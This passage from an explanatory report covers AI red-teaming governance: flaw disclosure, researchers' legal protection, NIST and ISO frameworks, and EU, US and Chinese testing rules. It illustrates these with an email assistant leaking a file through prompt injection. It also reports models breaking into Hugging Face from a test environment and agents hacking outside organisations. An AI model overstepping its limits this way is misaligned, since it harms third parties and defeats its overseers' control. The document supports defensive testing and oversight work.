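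Reports also need checking. SecurityWeek describes a dispute over a publicly claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that the model hadn't produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A report with the exact model version, settings and full conversation would make such disputes much easier to resolve.

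In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of engagement for researchers. They also call for developers to run broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and for shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. The shared infrastructure would address the training-data case most directly. Its main difficulty is that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers, so whoever runs it would need strong security and a clear rule about who can see which reports.

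### What legal protection do outside researchers have?

A hired red team has a contract, but an independent researcher may have only the terms of service they accepted when opening an account. If those terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, the company can close the account, which alone can end the research, and perhaps sue for breach of contract.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are entitled to see information don't exceed their authorised access just by using it for an improper purpose. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account is therefore much safer legally than one who uses prompt injection to open a stranger's files.

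In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also defines this research in terms of security flaws, so its protection is less clear for someone testing whether a chatbot discriminates or encourages self-harm. Other countries have their own laws, such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, and a test can easily involve servers in several countries.

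Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. An exemption covers good-faith security research, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to add one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

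Bug bounties pay researchers and give them permission to test, but only within a stated scope. When OpenAI launched its bounty programme in April 2023, it paid for conventional security flaws and excluded jailbreaks, so it helps to check whether a programme covers the model's behaviour or just the website around it. Prize contests such as Gray Swan's more readily accept jailbreaks and prompt injection, but contestants attack simulated deployments, so they are unlikely to find a faulty connector in a real company's product.

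A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. The bug bounty company HackerOne introduced one specifically for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that conflict with it. They also agree to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The AI safe harbour covers unwanted model behaviour that may not count as a security flaw under older policies.

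The promise is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If the company with the email assistant adopted it, a researcher could test the company's software but would still need permission from the model developer to attack the model, and perhaps from the cloud provider too. The company could help by listing on its disclosure page which parts of the assistant it can authorise people to test, and by setting up a test account with an invented mailbox so that nobody has to use a real one.

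## What do the main governance frameworks ask organisations to do?

The company with the email assistant found its leak because someone decided to hire a red team. Governance frameworks are meant to make such testing routine and ensure that the results reach someone who can stop the launch.

### Outcomes, controls, evidence and review

A framework usually starts with the outcomes an organisation should achieve. For the email assistant, one outcome might be that outsiders can't use it to obtain confidential files. The organisation then needs a control to achieve this, such as software that sends nothing until an employee presses a button. It also needs evidence that someone else can check, perhaps an automatic test for messages sent without a button press, plus a month of logs. Somebody also has to review the control from time to time. If the reviewer finds in the logs that employees approve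 every message within half a second, the control is doing very little.

Voluntary guidance mostly describes outcomes and lets each organisation choose controls to achieve them. A control catalogue is a long list of safeguards to choose from. A certifiable standard sets requirements that an outside auditor can check before issuing a certificate. None of these is binding unless a law or contract makes it so.

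Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches NIST's guidance on generative AI with entries in a control catalogue, so a company that already uses the catalogue can look up which controls are relevant. A match doesn't show that the company has put the control in place. Guidance can also become a standard. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST has drafted templates for public documents about AI systems and plans to submit the final version to a standards body.

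### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. It has four functions:

- **Govern** covers the organisation itself, including its policies, its division of responsibilities and the amount of risk it will tolerate.
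- **Map** is the work of finding out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** is testing for those problems and recording the results.
- **Manage** is ranking the risks, deciding what to do about each one and continuing to watch the system after launch.

According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), Govern applies to every stage of an organisation's AI risk management, while staff can apply the other three functions to a particular system at a particular stage. NIST expects most users to start with Map after setting up Govern, but they may use the functions in any order.

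NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, which it words as outcomes. One subcategory of *Govern* is that "mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". Under *Manage*, organisations have to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. NIST adds that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem, so deciding not to launch is an acceptable result.

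Organisations may also choose which categories to apply. This lets a small charity and a large bank use the same framework, but a supplier can say it follows the AI RMF after adopting only a few of the outcomes, so customers should ask which ones it has adopted.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, NIST said it was still revising the framework and would update the accompanying Playbook of suggestions afterwards. A supplier that advertises compliance with "AI RMF 2.0" should therefore have to say which document it means. The planned cuts hardly affect tests for leaked files. But if a company tests for bias or false statements mainly because NIST recommends doing so, it should write down its own reasons, since the next edition may no longer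 provide them.

### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the AI RMF to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024) is better known by its subtitle, Generative AI Profile, or its number, AI 600-1. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false statements, harmful bias, leaks of private data and help with weapons. It suggests actions under the AI RMF's subcategories and labels each with the risks it addresses.

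NIST wrote the profile under President Biden's since-revoked order on AI but still offers it as a companion to the framework. Some of it is dated. For example, it cites research in which language models gave little more help with planning a biological attack than a search engine would. That research tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its findings may not hold for models released in 2026.

The working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). The profile therefore has many suggestions about watermarks and digital signatures but few about what an agent's tools should be allowed to do, so companies that use agents will need to find that advice elsewhere.

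Testing gets much more attention. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, highlights NIST's concern that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or unlike real use. NIST suggests remedies that include red teaming and field testing.

Red teaming appears under all four functions. Under Govern, NIST suggests writing policies for exercises such as red teaming. Under Map, it recommends such exercises to find unforeseen failures. Most of the detail is under Measure, where NIST suggests testing whether a system resists prompt injection, poisoned data and attempts to copy the model, and whether criminals could use it to attack others. Under Manage, red teaming is one way to check that safeguards still work.

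Some of the less prominent suggestions are also worth following. The people who run these exercises shouldn't be directly involved in developing the same model, and the organisation should record the instructions it gives them. A record is useful because Feffer and colleagues' experiment showed that the wording of instructions can noticeably change how many attacks succeed. NIST also warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests.

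### One leak, four functions

The leak of the takeover price could fall under three of the profile's 12 risks. The price is sensitive data, so it could count under Data Privacy, and it is also a trade secret, which NIST puts under Intellectual Property. The attack that exposed it was a prompt injection, which NIST discusses under Information Security.

Anyone who searches the profile by risk can miss relevant actions. The action that most directly covers the leak suggests red-teaming the system for disclosure of confidential, personal or proprietary information. NIST labelled it with three risks, but not Data Privacy. A privacy officer who filtered by that label would miss it, so it is safer to read all of Measure.

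| Function | Relevant suggestions in the profile | What the company could show |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Keep an inventory with model versions, known issues, sensitive data and human overseers; set minimum standards for approval | An entry for the assistant, and a written limit on leaks |
| Map | Test how data moves through the system; use red teaming to look for unforeseen failures | A diagram in which strangers' emails and company files reach the same input |
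| Measure | Red-team for leaks and prompt injection; share the results with whoever can approve release | The report of 9 leaks in 40 runs, with proof that the chief operating officer received it |
| Manage | Reduce, transfer, avoid or accept the risk; record the decision; check that safeguards keep working | A decision to require a button press, the retest and a date for the next one |

The weakest point in this chain is the minimum standard for approval, because NIST lets the company choose the number. If the company wants 95% confidence that an attack of this kind works less than 1% of the time, it needs about 300 independent runs without a leak. If it sets the limit at 25%, the assistant passes its first test with a leak rate of 22.5%. The company could then approve the assistant unchanged and truthfully say that it had set a limit and applied it. Senior managers should agree on the limit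 before they see any results, and explain it in terms of what a leak would cost.

The company also depends on suppliers. NIST suggests writing an incident response plan for third-party AI, with an owner for each task, and rehearsing it regularly. For this company, that would include finding phone contacts at the model's developer and the mail connector's supplier, and testing the numbers. NIST also suggests contracts that specify who is liable for incidents and require suppliers to report serious ones. A company of 400 people may have little power to change a large developer's contract, but it can check before launch whether the contract requires the developer to report serious incidents.

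More detailed guidance on the Measure step may follow. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (test, evaluation, verification and validation), for organisations that want to build tests around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Comments closed on 6 October 2026.

### Two NIST projects for security teams

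To use the AI RMF, a security team has to learn a new set of functions. NIST is also working on two projects that add coverage of AI to documents that these teams already use.

The first is the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. That framework arranges security outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, consider those outcomes from three angles, which they call focus areas:

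- **Secure** is about protecting AI systems, so it covers the email assistant and its permissions.
- **Defend** is about using AI for security work, such as sorting the alerts that the assistant's monitoring produces. It includes the difficulties of doing so.
- **Thwart** is about resisting attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing scam emails.

A company with no AI of its own still has to think about Thwart, because its attackers may use AI. Red teaming an AI system mainly serves Secure, so good results are weak evidence that staff wouldn't fall for an AI-written scam.

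The December 2025 text is what NIST calls an initial preliminary draft, and NIST has not yet released a full public draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, but in November its page for the project, since renamed the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

*NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs assessing a company's cybersecurity diligence. That is plausible for the finished version, but the preliminary draft is a poor benchmark because NIST was still asking readers whether it covered the right topics. Security teams can use the draft now as a list of questions, though it is too early to write it into a contract.

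The second project starts from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. One of these is least privilege, the rule that a user or program should have only the access its job requires. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. An overlay for an email assistant might explain how to apply least privilege when a model chooses which files to open.

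NIST first called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 it changed the name to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), to comply with the president's order on terminology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases:

1. adapting and using a generative assistant or language model;
2. using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a model that estimates whether a borrower will repay;
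3. using a single agent;
4. using several agents together;
5. security controls for AI developers.

At the time of the renaming, NIST listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026 for the overlays. The outline covers only predictive AI, so a company with a generative assistant or an agent has no draft overlay to follow and has to choose and adapt controls from SP 800-53 on its own. NIST's taxonomy of attacks can help with that choice, and is one of the documents on which NIST plans to base the overlays.

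The overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they are well suited to the case of the leaked takeover price. They will help much less with an assistant that gives a distressed employee dangerous advice, which is a reason to keep using the AI RMF alongside them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Unlike NIST's guidance, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard that an organisation can certify against. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It specifies requirements for an AI management system, which is how an organisation sets policies and objectives for AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, checks its own work and corrects problems.

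To meet the standard, the company with the email assistant would first define the scope of its management system. It would then assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society, and decide how to treat those risks. An annex lists 38 controls for areas such as data, suppliers and information for users. The company would compare its own controls with that list and write a statement of applicability, in which it lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others. It would then need regular internal audits and reviews by senior management.

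Independent certification bodies, not ISO itself, certify organisations. Their auditors normally read the organisation's documents first, then interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It means that, as far as the auditors could tell from their sample, the organisation's management system met the standard's requirements within the stated scope.

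Certification doesn't show that any particular model resists attack. The auditors aren't there to attack the assistant, and the standard sets no maximum rate of leaks. It requires planned testing of AI systems with documented criteria, but not red teaming. Suppose the company records 9 leaks in 40 runs, judges the risk tolerable under its own criteria, has the chief operating officer sign the decision and sets a date to review it. A good auditor would ask hard questions about those criteria, but the company might well keep its certificate even though any stranger could still email the assistant and receive a confidential file.

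The certificate is more useful for predicting what happens after a model update, because a working management system makes it more likely that somebody will notice the change and order a retest. A customer should therefore want both a red-team report and a certificate, and should check the certificate's scope first, because it may cover the supplier's recruitment software but not the email assistant.

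ISO/IEC 27001, the older and more widely used standard, has the same basic structure and also leads to a certificate. It covers information security, so auditors look at how an organisation protects all kinds of information, whether on computers, on paper or in people's heads. The current edition (2022) lists 93 controls in an annex, including one for security testing during development.

The takeover price falls under both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, but the difference between them is clearer when nothing leaks. If the assistant drafts harsher replies to people with foreign names, an ISO/IEC 27001 audit could easily have no reason to look at it, because no information has leaked and no one has broken in. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company should have considered that harm in its impact assessment. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can reuse much of its work on access, suppliers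 and incidents, but it would be wrong to present that certificate as evidence that it manages AI well.

### The documents side by side

| Document | Main audience | Unit of requirement | Red teaming | Certificate? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Outcome | Asks for security evaluation, leaves the method open | No | In use since January 2023; revision in progress |
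| Generative AI Profile | The same, for generative AI | Suggested action | Suggested under all four functions | No | In use since July 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Security and AI staff | Cybersecurity outcome, seen from three focus areas | Fits under the Cybersecurity Framework's outcome on tests and exercises | No | Preliminary draft; NIST reviewing comments in November 2026 |
| SP 800-53 overlays (COSIS) | Teams that secure AI systems | Control | SP 800-53 has a penetration-testing control with a red-team option; no generative overlay yet | No | Concept paper and one outline, for predictive AI |
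| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that build, provide or use AI | Management requirement, plus 38 listed controls | Requires planned testing, doesn't insist on red teaming | Yes | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Organisations that hold information | Management requirement, plus 93 listed controls | Lists security testing, not AI red teaming | Yes | Current edition from 2022 |

A company can combine several of these frameworks without repeating all the work, because one red-team report can serve as evidence under all of them. For the email assistant, it would be sensible to start with the questions from the Generative AI Profile, then take controls from SP 800-53, and consider ISO/IEC 42001 only if customers ask for a certificate. Frameworks that assign duties to named roles address a gap in NIST's outcomes, which include clear roles but don't specify who should fill them.

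### Do frameworks change anything besides the paperwork?

Critics say that governance frameworks mostly produce documents, and the Generative AI Profile gives this criticism some support. Of the 58 actions it suggests under Govern, 21 begin with "Establish", and these usually call for a policy, a procedure or a plan. A company could write all of these documents in a month with the help of a language model, without changing its email assistant.

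But some paperwork is useful. An inventory that lists the model behind each product lets a company find the affected products in minutes when it hears of a flaw that several models share, such as the leak of memorised training data. Without one, somebody has to ask every department. The written limit on leaks is useful too, because it is harder to argue for launching an assistant that exceeds a limit already on file under a senior manager's name.

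There is little evidence that frameworks change practice. NIST's section on the effectiveness of the AI RMF describes benefits it expects users to see, rather than measured ones. In May 2026, more than three years after the framework came out, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The resulting report covers gaps in preparedness and response, and NIST lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the work still to do, so the framework hadn't settled these matters for everyone. But the workshop didn't compare organisations that used the framework with those that didn't, so it can't show whether organisations that used it were better prepared.

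Frameworks probably have more effect when an outsider asks for the evidence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. Its components include testing, documentation, and internal audit with independent challenge (OCC, 2026). A bank with only a testing policy would struggle when an examiner asked for the test results. The prospect of examination gives banks a reason to run tests, but it doesn't establish that the tests are good or that customers suffer fewer failures.

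A company can check fairly easily whether adopting a framework has changed its own practice. The Generative AI Profile suggests measuring the rate at which the organisation carries out recommendations from security checks and incidents. If the company fixed 4 of its 10 serious red-team findings within 90 days in the year before it adopted a framework, and 9 of 10 in the year after, it has probably changed more than its paperwork. However, the numbers are small, and a new security manager could have caused the improvement. The company should also have somebody retest the findings marked as fixed, because staff can close a ticket without fixing the flaw.

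## What testing and oversight does the law require?

Unlike voluntary frameworks, legal duties are usually enforced by an authority that can punish violations. As of December 2026, few laws require anyone to red-team an AI system before people use it, and the clearest such duty applies only to developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | Who must comply | Testing | Who sees the results | After a breach | Status |
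|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | The EU's AI Office | Fines, restrictions or recall | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Testing against limits set in advance; protection from attack | Authorities, and sometimes an outside assessor | Fines or withdrawal | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
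| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | None, but they must monitor the system and keep logs | The provider and authorities receive incident reports | Fines | Same dates |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Classified test of hacking ability | Government agencies | No penalty | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No set test; large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments | The public and a state office | Up to $1 million per violation | Took effect 1 January 2026 |
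| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats | Effective date 1 January 2027 |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Generative AI services open to the public | Question banks and pass rates | Regulators | Penalties under separate rules | Took effect 1 November 2025 |

### General-purpose models in the European Union

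The AI Act uses "provider" for both developers and companies that build systems around somebody else's model. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of these models must evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". activeMind.legal's *Article 55* also lists duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The article doesn't specify a number of attempts or a pass rate. But a developer would struggle to justify a fixed list of old attacks as "state of the art" testing now that Nasr and colleagues have beaten so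 many defences with adaptive attacks.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter covers four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, report to the AI Office on each model and normally bring in independent evaluators. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing does not create an automatic presumption that a developer complies with the Act, and developers that don't sign must still meet its requirements some other way.

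Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers. If those fail, it can demand information or access to the model, require safeguards, or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models.

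In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

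The Act may not cover models that escape from a test, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased model was still exempt when it attacked somebody. The Commission could reply that the exemption ended when the model reached someone else's servers, because it doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed.

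The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what developers tell it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results itself.

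### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The Act's other testing duties apply to high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 9, the provider must test such a system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. The Act leaves the choice of thresholds to the provider, and a maximum leak rate would fit this scheme well. Under Article 15, the system must be suitably accurate and robust, and must resist attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model.

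These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the examples above. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons were late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. According to a parliamentary briefing cited by Gao, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

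The delay also gives vendors more time to qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor could start selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without ever doing the required tests. If regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change, most generative products would lose the exemption fairly quickly.

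An amendment to the Act has made testing more urgent. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover an ordinary image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards have to account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, which a provider can hardly check without adversarial testing. The regulation's preamble mentions red teaming as a possible legitimate use where a defence exists under national law, so testers need legal advice for each country before they start.

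### The United States: a federal invitation and state duties

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which are organisations that get early access. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release usually comes after the partner stage, so the total delay may be longer.

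The order gives agencies no power to block a release and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review, and The Next Web reports that Trump cancelled its signing in May because he feared it "could dull America’s edge on AI technology". TechTarget questions whether the 30-day review will really be voluntary for companies that want federal contracts. That doubt is reasonable because a developer may not want to refuse a request from its customer.

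The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the NSA's director would both help set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It also objects that the order contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, and proposes that NIST publish some. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and those run by MITRE, act as independent assessors. It concedes that this would take more time and money, but considers it manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

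Those centres would be independent of AI developers, which is an improvement, but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them. The NSA sponsors one of the proposed assessors, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre could still catch technical errors, but it might hesitate to embarrass its sponsor.

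A customer would learn little from either version of the scheme. The test is classified and measures what a model could do to other people's computers, so it wouldn't show whether an email assistant leaks files. Earlier agreements that gave NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also provided no public transparency about testing, and they didn't include every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

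A voluntary industry accord followed on 29 September 2026. It creates no legal duty to test, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, could still act against a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and didn't. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. An inquiry is not a finding that either company broke the law. The ban on deception doesn't require red teaming, but a company that advertises tests it never ran risks violating the ban.

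California and New York have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar publication requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law prescribes an attack method or a maximum failure rate, so a developer could run weak tests, report them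 accurately, and still comply.

Federal law could override both. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Pre-emption would need an act of Congress or a court ruling, because an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Congressional Research Service describes one bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models. Uuk reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly over voters' concerns about AI and data centres, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Developers should check the status of both state laws before each release.

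### China's numerical standard

China's standard on generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets the kind of numerical requirements that the European and American rules leave out. It applies to services offered to the public and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from discrimination and leaked trade secrets to incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

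An appendix describes how to measure this. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updates it monthly, and draws at least 1,000 for manual checks and at least 1,000 for automatic checks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

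The limit on wrongful refusals is a good idea, but the 90% average is a poor guide to serious failures. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The bank needs only 20 questions on trade secrets, so a sample of half the bank would contain about ten. A model that revealed a secret in all ten could still score 99%. A prepared question bank also has the usual limits of a fixed test. The standard also requires monitoring for injection attacks, regular checks for backdoors and a new safety assessment after important updates, but it sets no pass rates for them.

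These numbers are recommendations, since GB/T marks a recommended standard and the appendix is labelled "for reference". The binding rules are the Interim Measures of 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the Measures as regulating these services directly and an earlier draft of the standard as a supporting document. Developers still have a strong reason to follow the standard, because regulators can use it when a company registers a service. CSET, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

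### Should testing be compulsory?

The main weakness of voluntary testing is that careless developers can decline it. Competition also discourages testing, because a developer that waits 30 days for a government review may lose customers to one that doesn't. A legal requirement that applies to every developer removes that disadvantage. It also gives a regulator the right to demand records, which is useful when a developer has a commercial reason to describe its tests favorably.

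Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that legislators are bad at designing tests. Attacks change within months, while the EU needed a new regulation just to change its dates. Executive Order 14409 also warns against "overly burdensome regulation" that stifles innovation. Developers may share more with an agency that can't fine them. Thorough testing also finds more flaws, so a law that punished developers for the flaws they reported would discourage it.

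The objection that tests can be badly designed is strong against fixed question banks but much weaker against Article 55, which leaves the method open. However, this makes the regulator's job harder, because the AI Office has to tell serious tests from token ones and has few people to do it. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle the argument either, because Article 55 already applied to OpenAI's systemic-risk models but the Commission's enforcement powers were still a few weeks away.

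Comparing incident rates under the two approaches would help, but the effects would be hard to separate because the largest developers sell in both Europe and the United States. On the present evidence, it seems sensible to require developers to test their most capable models, keep full records and report serious incidents, while leaving the methods to guidance that experts can update quickly. Developers should face heavier penalties for hiding a flaw or failing to look for one than for finding one.

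### What this means for an ordinary company

The company with the email assistant doesn't train large models, so Article 55, the US order and the two state laws don't apply to it. Light fine-tuning wouldn't normally change this. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Summarising mail isn't a high-risk use either.

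That would change if managers started using the assistant to rank job applicants by their emails. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, and a company that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider, with all the testing duties from December 2027. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider would have to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and give the company access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company should check for such a clause before anyone tries this.

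If the company instead bought a finished recruitment tool and used it as intended, it would be a deployer under Article 26. It would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, tell its workers about it and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to red-team the tool. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that national authorities, not the AI Office, handle most systems of this kind.

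Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, and the company may need a similar notice if its assistant answers outsiders automatically. The amended Act also already requires the company to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

For the email assistant, EU data protection law matters more than the AI Act. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires security that matches the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing it. The article doesn't mention red teaming, but a company that connects an agent to mailboxes full of personal data and never tests what a stranger's email can make it do would struggle to defend that decision after a leak.

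With 400 employees, the company could qualify for lower maximum fines under the AI Act as a "small mid-cap", depending on its finances. The maximum fine for most breaches would then be the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, instead of the higher. If its turnover were €80 million, the limit would be €2.4 million.

The company can also use information that its supplier must disclose. Large developers publish reports under California's law, and developers selling in the EU must inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. If that information is inadequate, the company can complain to the AI Office, which Gao reports has opened a channel for this purpose. These documents describe the model, so the company still has to test the complete assistant itself.

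## Who is responsible for what when a system is deployed?

The company with the email assistant didn't train the model, doesn't own the computers that run it and bought the mail connector from somebody else. If a confidential file leaks, each supplier can plausibly blame another, but the people harmed will still blame the company. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes an airline whose chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and made it pay the customer $812.02. A deployer therefore has good reason to settle who does what before launch.

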